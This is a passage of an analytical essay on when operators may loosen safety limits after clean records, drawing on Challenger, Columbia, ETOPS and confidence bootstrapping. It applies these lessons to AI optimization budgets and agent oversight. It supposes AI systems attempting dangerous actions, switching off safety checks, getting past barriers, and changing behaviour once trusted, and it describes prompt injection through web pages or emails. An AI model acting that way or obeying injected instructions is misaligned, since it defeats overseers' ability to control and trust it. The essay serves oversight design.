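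Critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, reply that survival is itself evidence. Suppose people think it equally likely that a new technology is harmless and that it has a 50% chance of killing everyone within a century. Before the century begins, they can calculate a probability of 1/2 that the technology is harmless and they survive, and 1/4 that it is dangerous and they survive. If they survive, they should therefore raise their probability that it is harmless to 2/3. A survivor who stayed at 1/2 because only survivors could ask the question would be abandoning a correct calculation without having learned anything it left out.

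This reply seems right for a single world with a known starting point. It is less decisive if there are many civilizations like ours, because some would then survive even if the technology were dangerous. The answer then depends on whether predicting more survivors should count in a hypothesis's favour, which theorists of observer selection dispute. The dispute matters little for setting a budget, because neither answer would justify loosening it. If the critics are right, 10,000 clean runs favour the lower of the two rates by a factor of 1.10, and if they are wrong, the factor is 1, meaning the runs favour neither rate.

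Finally, no clean record can rule out behaviour that begins only after trust has been granted, as Singh (2026) emphasizes in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*.

### Precursors

An operator can still learn about an unseen harm by studying something other than its absence. One possibility is a precursor, a less serious and more frequent event that signals that the harm is closer than people believed. The harm rate can then be split into two factors:

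harm rate = rate of precursors × chance that a precursor leads to harm

Suppose an AI system attempts a dangerous action once in 10,000 runs, and a human reviewer misses one attempt in 1,000. Harm then occurs once in 10 million runs. Nobody could confirm that rate by waiting for harm, but a million runs would contain about a hundred attempts, enough to measure the attempt rate fairly well. Similarly, Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles of driving can be enough to support a claim about crashes or injuries, while a claim about deaths takes hundreds of millions.

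The second factor is the weak point, because people often carry it over from another system. About 6% of injury crashes in Waymo's human benchmark involve a serious injury or a death, compared with under 2% for Waymo's own cars. Using the human ratio to predict Waymo's serious crashes from its minor ones would have overestimated them by a factor of more than three. That error is in the safe direction, but with another system it could be an underestimate. The mix of crashes also changed. Crashes serious enough to set off an airbag fell by 95% at intersections but by only 41% in rear-end collisions.

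Optimization can systematically change the ratio. If a system loses points for every visible near miss, it will select actions that avoid visible near misses, which may not avoid the harm. A cap on the likelihood ratio does not prevent this, because it allows precursors to disappear entirely while the harm becomes 2^b times as likely.

Some harms also have no milder form. Waymo says it counts "serious injury or worse" instead of serious injury alone because a technology that mostly killed people and seldom injured them would otherwise look safe. And a precursor is useful only if people treat it as a warning. NASA found damaged seals before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger but did not treat them as a warning.

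### Stress tests

Testers can create a dangerous situation instead of waiting for one to arise. The miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for the reviewer who is supposed to catch dangerous attempts may come from obvious cases, and the reviewer might miss one in ten of the subtle attempts that the system actually makes. The harm rate would then be 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10 million. Testers could hardly tell these two rates apart from 10,000 clean runs, and they would need about 297,000 clean runs in ordinary operation to shift the odds by a factor of 19 toward the lower rate. If they plant subtle attempts and the reviewer catches 29 in a row, the odds shift by the same amount.

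The optimizer can also help find dangerous cases. In the earlier example, a quantilizer switched off a safety check once in 1,000 runs at 10 bits, but only once in 100,000 at 3.3 bits. If the operator runs the 10-bit version in a sandbox, where its actions have no real effects, there is a 95% chance of seeing it switch off the check at least once within 3,000 runs. At 3.3 bits, the same chance would take about 300,000 runs. Testing at the proposed budget therefore gives direct evidence about actions that would almost never appear in the record at the current budget.

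A passed stress test proves much less than a failed one. Littlewood and Strigini explain why by comparing software with physical structures. If a bridge holds twice its intended load, engineers can infer that it will hold the intended load, because its behaviour changes smoothly with weight. Software lacks this continuity and fails on particular combinations of events that needn't look extreme, so Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing as more useful for finding faults than for measuring dependability. Tests also show only how the system behaves if a given situation arises, not how often it will arise or whether the testers have failed to think of others.

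Simulation can provide evidence about fatal crashes without waiting for deaths to occur. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software in simulation. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. But the tests only covered crashes that humans had caused, and a machine may have fatal crashes of a kind that no human would. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as one possible cause of such crashes.

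Cheap computing has made it possible to run far more tests in simulation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that simulation has relaxed the old limit on the number of tests. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is accurate and whether each result is correctly judged a pass or a failure. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits the one feature that matters, a billion clean simulated runs do not reduce that chance.

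### Knowledge of mechanism

The strongest evidence about an unseen harm is an explanation of why it can't happen. An AI system without access to a payment account can't empty it, however strongly the system is optimized, because b bits of optimization multiply the probability of a harm by at most 2^b, and here that probability is zero.

Explanations can be wrong, and a simple model shows how much that matters. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, let f be the assessor's confidence that the software is free of any fault that could cause the failure, and r the chance of failure in each run if it isn't. Then

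P(no failure in n runs) = f + (1 − f) × (1 − r)^n

As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the first stays constant. With 99% confidence in the explanation, the chance of harm never exceeds 1%, however long the system runs. The same limit holds however much the system is optimized. Suppose that a barrier around some dangerous action has a 1% chance of containing a hole, and that the base policy would find the hole once in a million runs. Over 100,000 runs, the chance of harm is about 0.1% under the base policy. With 10 bits of optimization, the system may find the hole almost certainly if there is one, so the chance of harm rises to the 1% limit.

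Rushby and colleagues offer this as an explanation of how aircraft certification works in practice. An aircraft type might make a thousand test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by the time they wrote. The tests can't support a prediction for a whole service life, but together with a high f they may support one for a small fleet over six months. If those months pass without failure, they support a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six. This resembles the rule of one bit per clean year, except that the aircraft don't change, so the risk per flight stays the same as exposure grows. Under the one-bit rule, each year's decisions may be twice as dangerous as those that produced the record.

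A ceiling of 1% is too high for an operator who tolerates one chance in a million, so the operator needs to know how high f can go. A design method's past successes can't raise it very far. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that a method will succeed next time, for an assessor who had no prior view and has seen it succeed n times out of n. Ten successes give 92%, and reaching 99% requires 98. *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* (Littlewood and Wright, 1995) models the case in more detail and also finds that excellent records from earlier, similar products raise confidence in a new one only modestly.

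A mathematical proof can do better, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may omit the route by which harm occurs. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties of software later turned out to be false. An assessor would need that frequency to set f.

Adding a second barrier helps less than people tend to expect. If each of two barriers fails once in 1,000 attempts, both fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions together improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. An input on which one program fails is probably a hard one, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. An optimizer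 makes this worse if it gains anything by getting past the barriers, since it will favour the cases in which both fail.

Simpler mechanisms are also easier to assess. Jackson and colleagues doubted that anyone could verify the neural networks that interpret a self-driving car's surroundings, so they proposed verifying a small monitor instead. Before each manoeuvre, the main system must give the monitor signed sensor readings showing that the way ahead is clear. The monitor only checks the readings, which is much easier than finding them, and blocks the manoeuvre if they don't show a clear path. A similar monitor might check an AI agent's requests to a payment system. The guarantee still depends on the sensors, and it covers only the dangers that the designers thought to include in the check.

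## Why do organizations loosen limits when nothing has gone wrong?

Organizations often loosen their limits after a long run without harm, even though such a run is almost no evidence about harms too rare to have been seen. The best-documented case is NASA's space shuttle. On January 28, 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. NASA and the company that built the boosters, Morton Thiokol, had known for years that gas was damaging the seals in these joints, but they continued the flights because earlier ones had returned safely.

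The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, meaning the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because they have had no bad result. Her 1996 book on the launch decision describes a cycle of five steps:

1. A flight produces a signal of possible danger.
2. Officials formally acknowledge the signal.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
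5. The shuttle flies again.

The reviews failed because engineers compared each new result with the last one they had accepted instead of with the original standard. The limit therefore loosened a little each time, and no one ever had to justify the total change.

### The record of the O-rings

Each space shuttle booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, a primary to hold the gas and a secondary as a backup, and putty was supposed to keep the heat away from both. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, so by the original standard any damage meant the design had failed.

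In 1977, before the first flight, a pressure test showed that the joints opened slightly under load when they should have closed. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". In December 1982, NASA officially stopped counting the secondary ring as a reliable backup. A few months later it waived the rule requiring a backup, but managers kept citing the secondary ring as a reason to fly.

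| Flight | What inspectors found | What reviewers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Did not discuss it before the next flight |
| 10th, February 1984 | Erosion at two joints | Accepted that future flights might have some erosion |
| 15th, January 1985 | Gas had passed primary rings, and heat had reached a secondary ring | Called the risk acceptable |
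| 17th, April 1985 | A primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; the secondary ring had lost 0.032 | Put a formal constraint on launches, then waived it each time |
| 22nd to 24th, October 1985 to January 1986 | Damage or leaked gas on all three flights | Kept flying; an entry of January 23, 1986 listed the problem as closed |

The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and NASA recovered the boosters from 23 of those flights. Inspectors found heat damage or leaked gas at one or more of the boosters' seals on 2 of the first 8 recovered flights and on 12 of the next 15.

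A safety check caused part of the increase. Before each launch, technicians tested the seals with compressed air. At low pressure the putty could hide a leaking ring, so NASA raised the pressure in stages. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty that directed jets of hot gas onto the rings. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage or leaks rose from 12% to 56% after the first pressure increase and to 88% after the second. Witnesses from both organizations told the Presidential Commission that they had known about this effect.

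Meanwhile, the definition of acceptable damage kept changing. In 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches cut away would still seal, so reviewers accepted erosion with a margin of about 5%. In February 1985, Thiokol warned in an 18-page analysis of the latest damage that cold weather made leaks more likely. By the time the matter reached NASA's top-level review, the analysis had shrunk to a one-page chart that left out temperature and cited the 1984 review as grounds for accepting the risk.

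Two months later, a ring lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Managers blamed a leak check done at too low a pressure and raised the pressure for that type of joint. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, imposed the launch constraint and then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. He testified that the constraint meant checking whether new damage was within "our experience base". That base included all the damage so far, so each bad result made the next one easier to accept.

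The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. Challenger's joints were at 31°F when it launched. Managers had looked at the flights with damaged seals and seen no pattern, because damage had occurred in both warm and cold weather, but they had left out the undamaged flights. Seals in the joints between booster segments had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

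The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, rejects the claim that the seals had a "safety factor of three" in his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Officials made this claim because erosion had gone only a third as deep as it would need to for a ring to fail. Feynman argues that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was never supposed to crack.

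Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Twenty-four safe flights in a row are only 1.27 times as likely if the managers were right as if the engineers were, so they could hardly settle the disagreement alone. The damaged seals were much better evidence, but managers had explained them away.

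He found the same drift in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. NASA's original rule, like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), let an engine run for half as long as two test engines had run without failure, and it counted any crack in a turbine blade as a failure. NASA first loosened the rule by applying it to separate parts instead of whole engines. It then let one set of blades run for 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Finally, some people argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

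### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia and hit its left wing. The damaged wing failed when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven people aboard died. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, but it had shed debris since the first flight in 1981, after which NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA staff gradually came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

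Some of the largest pieces came from a foam ramp near the front of the tank. The ramp had lost foam on at least six earlier flights, and NASA hadn't noticed two of these losses until the Board had it review the pictures. NASA had recorded a formal anomaly after every earlier loss it noticed, and someone had to resolve the anomaly or prove it harmless before the next flight. In October 2002 a large piece hit a booster, but managers assigned only an "action" to find the cause. They let the deadline slip until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's last.

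A briefing for the first of those flights argued that foam had caused no serious damage in 112 flights. But most of the 112 did not test what happens when a large piece of the ramp comes off. The briefing counted three flights on which that was known to have happened, and the true number was six. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next such loss will do serious damage is 1 in 5 after three harmless losses and 1 in 8 after six. Treating all 112 flights as tests gives 1 in 114.

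NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would not lose foam on the next flight. The Board found that the ramp had lost foam on about 10% of flights with usable pictures. The safety office had left out three of the known losses and had in effect counted flights without usable pictures as flights without a loss.

NASA had already had a close call in 1988, when debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis and exposed the metal underneath to the heat of re-entry. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander later said the heat might otherwise have burned through. Mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera during that flight, but managers decided against an inspection when foam hit Columbia 14 years later.

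### Why careful people kept going

The Presidential Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time", and Feynman compared the decisions to Russian roulette. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) reports that Vaughan began with a similar view, expecting to find managers knowingly breaking rules. In the archives, she instead found an organization that consistently followed a clear procedure for deciding whether to fly.

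In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings looked harmless to people who saw them one at a time. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less damage or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Others seemed weak because they came from unusual conditions that engineers didn't expect to recur, such as the cold before the January 1985 flight. Eventually damage became so common that people took it as a sign the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

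Schedules and budgets also influenced which problems NASA stopped flights for. It stopped them for problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not delay them to investigate an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers couldn't easily correct this because their information came from the project teams that had already judged the problem acceptable. The officials who approved Challenger's last launch did not know about the recent O-ring problems or about Thiokol's initial advice against launching below 53°F.

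The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who plays it knows that the next shot may be fatal, whereas most people at NASA sincerely believed that the problem was minor.

Several engineers saw the danger. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his vice president that a joint failure could kill the crew, and called it a mistake to fly "without fear of failure" while looking for a fix. His colleague Bob Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors, and testified that he had said so, but "not to the right people".

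### Experiments on near misses

An accident investigation starts from a disaster, so it can't show how often the same reasoning leads to no harm. Experiments can test part of the explanation. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) first asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss, in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

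In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. In one study, everyone saw the same data about failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often.

Surviving a danger is some evidence that it is small, but Dillon and Tinsley concluded that sensible learning from such evidence didn't fully account for the results. The near misses made the situation feel less risky to participants without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. One lucky escape should also barely change a well-supported estimate. If a system has failed in 10 of 100 trials, one more success lowers the observed failure rate from 10% to 9.9%.

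A near miss can be strong evidence of danger. Suppose a sound joint shows damage on 1% of flights and never fails, while a flawed joint shows damage on 50% of flights, including the 2% on which it fails completely. If the shuttle returns with a damaged joint, a reviewer who records only the safe return has evidence favouring the sound joint by a factor of 1.02. A reviewer who also records the damage has evidence favouring the flawed joint by a factor of 48.

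How people interpret a near miss also affects how much risk they take afterward. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about evacuating for a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. This held across different levels of expertise.

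The two papers share two researchers, so the second extends the first but is not an independent replication. Both also concern choices by individuals, and an organization with formal reviews may do better or worse. Still, the experiments make it less plausible that NASA's reaction was peculiar to NASA.

### AI agents and prompt injection

In a December 2025 essay, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI companies are normalizing deviance too. Willison (2025) quotes the essay at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger's main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something that a language model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Because models don't reliably ignore such instructions, a cautious design would treat their output as untrusted.

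Rehberger sees more and more systems that let model output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies gradually become less careful or stop requiring human review. He says they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison shares the concern and asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused economic harm that made headlines.

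The mechanism is plausible, but the comparison with Challenger is an analogy and can't establish how fast or how widely people are relaxing their oversight of agents. Measuring that would require records of how often users let an agent act without approval, and how this changes as they gain experience. Even if the records showed a clear increase, users might have learned which tasks an agent handles well, or they might have stopped paying attention. It could also be that those who trusted agents from the start were the ones who kept using them. It would help to know whether users relax oversight mainly on tasks where they could have noticed a mistake, and whether they become stricter again after a close call.

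The analogy with O-rings is also imperfect in ways that affect the risk. Attackers, unlike O-rings, choose their targets. They may ignore an agent that can only read files and become interested once it can make payments, so loosening a limit can itself attract attacks that the agent didn't face while it was building its clean record. Gas left marks on the O-rings that inspectors could find after a flight, whereas a failed injection may leave no trace unless someone logs it. On the other hand, agents can perform far more tasks in a week than the shuttle made flights, so operators can learn about moderately rare failures much faster than NASA could.

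### When loosening a limit is sound

However, loosening a limit is sometimes the right decision. People often write limits before they know much, and they tend to choose strict ones. Following every rule can also cause problems that the people who wrote them didn't consider. In a short-staffed hospital, doctors who complete every field on every form will treat fewer patients, so leaving some fields blank may be better. An organization that can never relax a rule can't learn that the rule is too strict, and calling every relaxation "deviance" assumes that the original rule was right.

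Long practice without visible harm doesn't show that a rule was unnecessary. *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (Banja, 2010) describes how even flagrant departures from medical standards can persist for years, although they cause many serious medical errors.

An operator can check whether the deployment record could have shown the harm if the limit had been needed. To do this, the operator compares how probable the record is if the limit is unnecessary with how probable it is if the limit is necessary. When the two probabilities are nearly equal, even a long record gives no reason to loosen the limit.

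Some of NASA's evidence partly passes this test. The laboratory rings with material cut away could have leaked, so when they sealed, that was evidence that a ring could tolerate some erosion. But it applied only to rings that had seated properly, so it could not have revealed the problem found after the April 1985 flight, when a ring never sealed. Flights at 53°F and above also could not show how the joints would behave at 31°F.

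Suppose a coding agent asks a developer to approve each command, and after 1,000 commands without harm the developer considers switching approval off. If the agent has read only the developer's own files, none of those commands tested its resistance to prompt injection, and the clean record is equally likely whether or not approval is needed. If the developer refused five dangerous commands, the approval step kept the record clean, and the next 1,000 commands may well include about five more dangerous ones. If the developer refused none, the agent may have proposed nothing dangerous, or the developer may have stopped reading the requests.

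A different record could justify loosening the limit. Suppose an agent proposes small refunds to customers and a person must approve each one. Staff check 500 proposals against the original orders and find no mistakes. If 1 in 100 proposals were wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes would be less than 1%, so the operator has good evidence that the error rate is below 1 in 100. An operator who can tolerate a 1% error rate could reasonably stop requiring approval for small refunds. The 500 proposals provide much less evidence about large refunds, or about what customers will try once they learn that nobody is checking.

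## What rule for tightening and loosening would hold up?

Aviation regulators have both tightened and loosened one safety limit because of what happened in service. An airliner with two engines must stay within a certain flying time of an airport, measured at its speed on one engine. If one engine stops, the aircraft has to reach that airport on the other, so a longer limit gives the second engine more time to fail. Regulators call flights beyond the basic 60-minute limit extended operations, or ETOPS.

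### From 60 minutes to five and a half hours

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the limit to 1936, when airlines flying aircraft with two piston engines had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles. In 1953, US regulators set the limit at 60 minutes. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the agency first allowed 75 minutes in 1977, for flights in the Caribbean. It allowed 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, and the 2007 rule made longer times possible.

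How far an aircraft may fly depends on how often engines of its type shut down in flight. The table uses the maximum shutdown rates in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the rule for approving aircraft designs. The last column is a simple calculation that assumes the two engines fail independently and every shutdown happens at the furthest permitted point.

| Limit | Highest shutdown rate, per 1,000 engine-hours | Loss of both engines, per billion flight hours |
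|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 10 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1.1 |

From the first row to the last, the limit nearly triples, but the calculated risk of losing both engines falls to about a ninth. NASA judged each damaged seal against the last damage it had accepted. The FAA instead demanded more reliable engines for longer flights, so it could loosen the limit without tolerating more harm.

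The operating record could support these steps because single engine shutdowns, the precursor to a double failure, happen often enough to count. The standard route to approval requires 250,000 engine-hours of service across the world fleet. At the 180-minute rate, that much flying should produce about five shutdowns. An engine that shut down at the 120-minute rate would have a 1.5% chance of producing five or fewer. The FAA could have learned almost nothing from the absence of double failures, which by the same calculation has a probability above 99.8% at either rate.

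Under the original guidance, airlines also needed 12 months of experience with the aircraft before 120-minute flights, and another 12 months of 120-minute flights before 180-minute flights. The FAA later accepted other evidence of competence instead, and most subsequent approvals took this accelerated route, according to FAA guidance.

One extension had weaker support. In 2000, at the industry's request, the FAA let flights in the North Pacific exceed the 180-minute limit by up to 15% when weather or airport conditions ruled out staying within it. The only experience the FAA required was an existing 180-minute approval.

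### Approval without a service record

With the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a way to approve an aircraft for extended operations before it had carried any passengers. The manufacturer must show that it has removed the causes of engine shutdowns found on its earlier aircraft. It must also test a complete engine installation and then take it apart for inspection, fly maximum-length diversions on one engine, and track every problem until it is solved.

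A mixed route combines most of these requirements with 15,000 engine-hours of service. At the 180-minute rate, one would expect only 0.3 shutdowns in that time, so this route relies almost entirely on the design evidence.

Assessments based on design evidence, made before a system operates, can be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. The FAA therefore keeps monitoring shutdowns after approval, however the manufacturer obtained it.

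### The 2018 cut

In April 2018, the FAA tightened the ETOPS limit for some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines. AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reports that the agency cut the limit from 330 to 140 minutes. The order banned extended operations for three of the engine variants.

The order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), cites several engine failures over the previous year and many findings of cracked blades. Rolls-Royce had also found that certain compressor blades vibrated at a resonant frequency when the engine ran at high thrust under some conditions. After one engine stops, pilots normally raise the thrust of the other and may keep it high for hours while they divert, which could cause that engine to fail too.

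This undermined the independence assumption behind the table above. Counting shutdowns on ordinary flights couldn't have revealed the problem, because engines on those flights rarely run at high thrust for so long. The FAA acted on precursors and an explanation of the mechanism, without waiting for a flight to lose both engines.

The FAA also acted fast. Its order took effect without prior public comment and gave airlines three days to revise their flight manuals. Nine days later, the FAA issued updated limits, which it called interim until the manufacturer had a modification ready. In January 2019, it limited extended operations for 787-8s with more variants of the engine (FAA, 2019).

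An AI system can have the same weakness if an agent's dangerous attempts come in bursts. A human reviewer may then be too busy to catch most of them, and multiplying the average attempt rate by the average miss rate would badly underestimate the harm.

### Confidence bootstrapping

Developers of self-driving cars commonly start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out how much confidence each stage without problems can justify in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022). They call the process confidence bootstrapping and use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid specifying a full prior.

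The assessor states one number, c, the confidence before operation that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. Suppose the system then completes T runs without one. The probability that the next k × T runs will also be clean is at least the smallest value, for x between 0 and 1, of

[c + (1 − c) × x^(k+1)] / [c + (1 − c) × x]

Here x is the probability that a faulty system would get through the first T runs. If x is near zero, the clean record has practically ruled the fault out. If x is near one, the fault is too rare to matter much in the next stage. The worst case lies in between. For c = 0.8 and k = 3, it occurs at x = 0.61 and gives a result of about 90%. T doesn't appear in the formula, so a clean month supports the same confidence in the next three months as a clean year does in the next three years.

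In their example, a decision maker is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants to be 90% confident that each stage will have no accidents. Test cars drive 10,000 kilometres a month. At that accident rate, 100 months of driving carry about a 1% risk of an accident, so for a small test fleet the rate is close enough to zero to use the formula with k = 3.

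| Month | Cars on the road | Clean car-months so far | Further car-months supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | None; the first month relies on prior confidence |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 onwards | 9 | 13 | 39, or about 4.3 months for nine cars |

The 80% confidence that the car has no relevant fault caps the total risk at 20%, so the risk doesn't grow by another 10% with every stage.

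The longer the next stage, the more prior confidence the assessor needs. To reach 95% confidence in a stage three times as long as the record, the assessor must start out 90% confident, while 50% is enough for a stage one-fifth as long as the record.

Fleet growth shortens the time a record covers. If cars join at a constant rate, total driving increases with the square of elapsed time, so a clean period of length t supports a further period of (√(k+1) − 1)t. With k = 3, a clean year supports one more year, instead of the three it would support if the fleet stayed the same size. An AI service whose use is growing quickly also reaches the end of its supported runs sooner than one with steady use.

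The method requires the system and its conditions of use to stay the same, so a summer of driving can't support a prediction about winter. A single mishap also removes all the confidence. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when a safe car should have no accidents, but say the method becomes inadequate once even an acceptable car would be expected to have some.

### From more runs to more optimization

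Confidence bootstrapping increases how much a system operates, while loosening an optimization budget changes what the system may do in each run. The two can be combined by treating each run with b extra bits as about 2^b old runs in the worst case, since the extra bits can multiply the harm rate by up to 2^b. With c = 0.8 and a 90% target, a clean year supports three more years at the old budget, 18 months with one extra bit, or four and a half months with three. This conversion extends the published method.

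The formula works only while the assumed harm rate is close enough to zero. It treats that rate as exactly zero and so sets no limit on loosening, but an operator who keeps loosening will eventually make the approximation false.

A second line of defence can reduce the risk before there is much of a record. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight and the other 10% have a probability of 1 in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces an accident risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight, nearly all of it from the chance that the certification was wrong.

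Strigini's remedy is a "backup claim", a weaker bound that should hold even if the main one fails. If the backup limits the accident probability to 1 in 10,000, the passenger's risk falls to about 1 in 100,000. Strigini writes that a backup claim "limits initial risk (after a while, it stops helping)". It stops helping because clean flights make higher accident rates implausible. With 90% confidence in the main claim, this backup no longer changes the conservative estimate after about 10,000 clean flights.

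For an AI agent that makes payments, a hard spending limit outside the agent's control could support a backup claim. The operator shouldn't remove the limit just because a long record has made it redundant, since loosening the optimization budget may raise the harm rate and make the backup useful again.

### Loosening criteria written in advance

An operator who decides what counts as good evidence after seeing it can nearly always find a reason to loosen, as NASA's managers did with the O-rings. Writing the criteria down beforehand makes any later shift in the standard visible.

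They also give people something to aim for. Before ETOPS, the FAA thought the industry could do no better than 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. Rates later fell to 0.01 or lower, which the agency credits to design improvements and maintenance programmes that manufacturers introduced to keep the fleet below the ETOPS maximum. A permanent 60-minute limit would have given them less reason to make those improvements.

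The criteria must set the number of attempts the operator gets. Suppose an operator will loosen the budget once a reviewer catches 29 planted dangerous actions in a row. A reviewer who misses one in ten has a 4.7% chance of passing on the first attempt. But if the operator keeps planting actions until the reviewer catches 29 in a row, the same reviewer has a 79% chance of passing within 300 actions.

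A fixed criterion can cause arguments about what it measures. Many comments on the FAA's 2007 rule sought to reduce the number of events that counted as shutdowns or to soften the consequences of a high rate. Continental and United, for example, worried that the definition would include some events in which the crew hadn't shut the engine down.

Criteria written early may also be wrong, because the people who write them still know little about how the system behaves in use. An operator should be able to correct them, but the corrected criteria should apply only to evidence collected after the change. Otherwise the operator could fit the criteria to evidence they already have.

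### Evidence that could have revealed the harm

The record also has to be capable of revealing the harm, which usually means keeping separate records for different situations. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in vehicles, estimates a separate failure probability for each situation and updates it as evidence accumulates.

Keeping a separate record for each kind of task slows progress. If an agent has 10,000 clean runs spread evenly over 50 kinds of task, each kind has 200. The 95% upper limit on the harm rate is then 1.5 in 100 for each kind, compared with 3 in 10,000 for the pooled record, which reduces the optimization budget by 5.6 bits. Pooling is reasonable when the operator has reason to think the tasks fail for the same reasons, but it can hide a dangerous kind of task among many safe ones.

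The stronger objection is that some harms have no precursor and no realistic test, so under this requirement their budgets might never loosen. They shouldn't loosen if a clean record is the only evidence. The operator could still justify loosening them by using the system's design as evidence of safety, as aircraft manufacturers do.

### A cap on total loosening

To show the effect of a cap, the table compares the operator's rule of adding one bit after every clean year with three alternatives. The yearly risk of harm starts at 1 in 10,000, and we assume it doubles with each extra bit.

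| Rule | Risk in year 13 | Risk of harm over 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| The budget never loosens | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| One bit after each clean year, up to three bits | 0.08% | 0.87% |
| Three extra bits from the first day | 0.08% | 1.0% |
| One bit after each clean year, with no cap | 41% | 62% |

The cap provides nearly all of the protection. Waiting for three clean years before using all three bits lowers the total risk by less than 0.2 percentage points, because a harm this rare would almost certainly not appear in that time.

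Waiting is more useful if the operator has badly underestimated the danger. If the yearly risk really started at 1 in 20, allowing three extra bits from the first day would mean a 40% chance of harm in the first year, compared with 5% under the gradual rule. The gradual rule would also give the operator time to notice precursors and stop. So gradual loosening guards mainly against dangers that become apparent quickly, and the cap guards against the rest.

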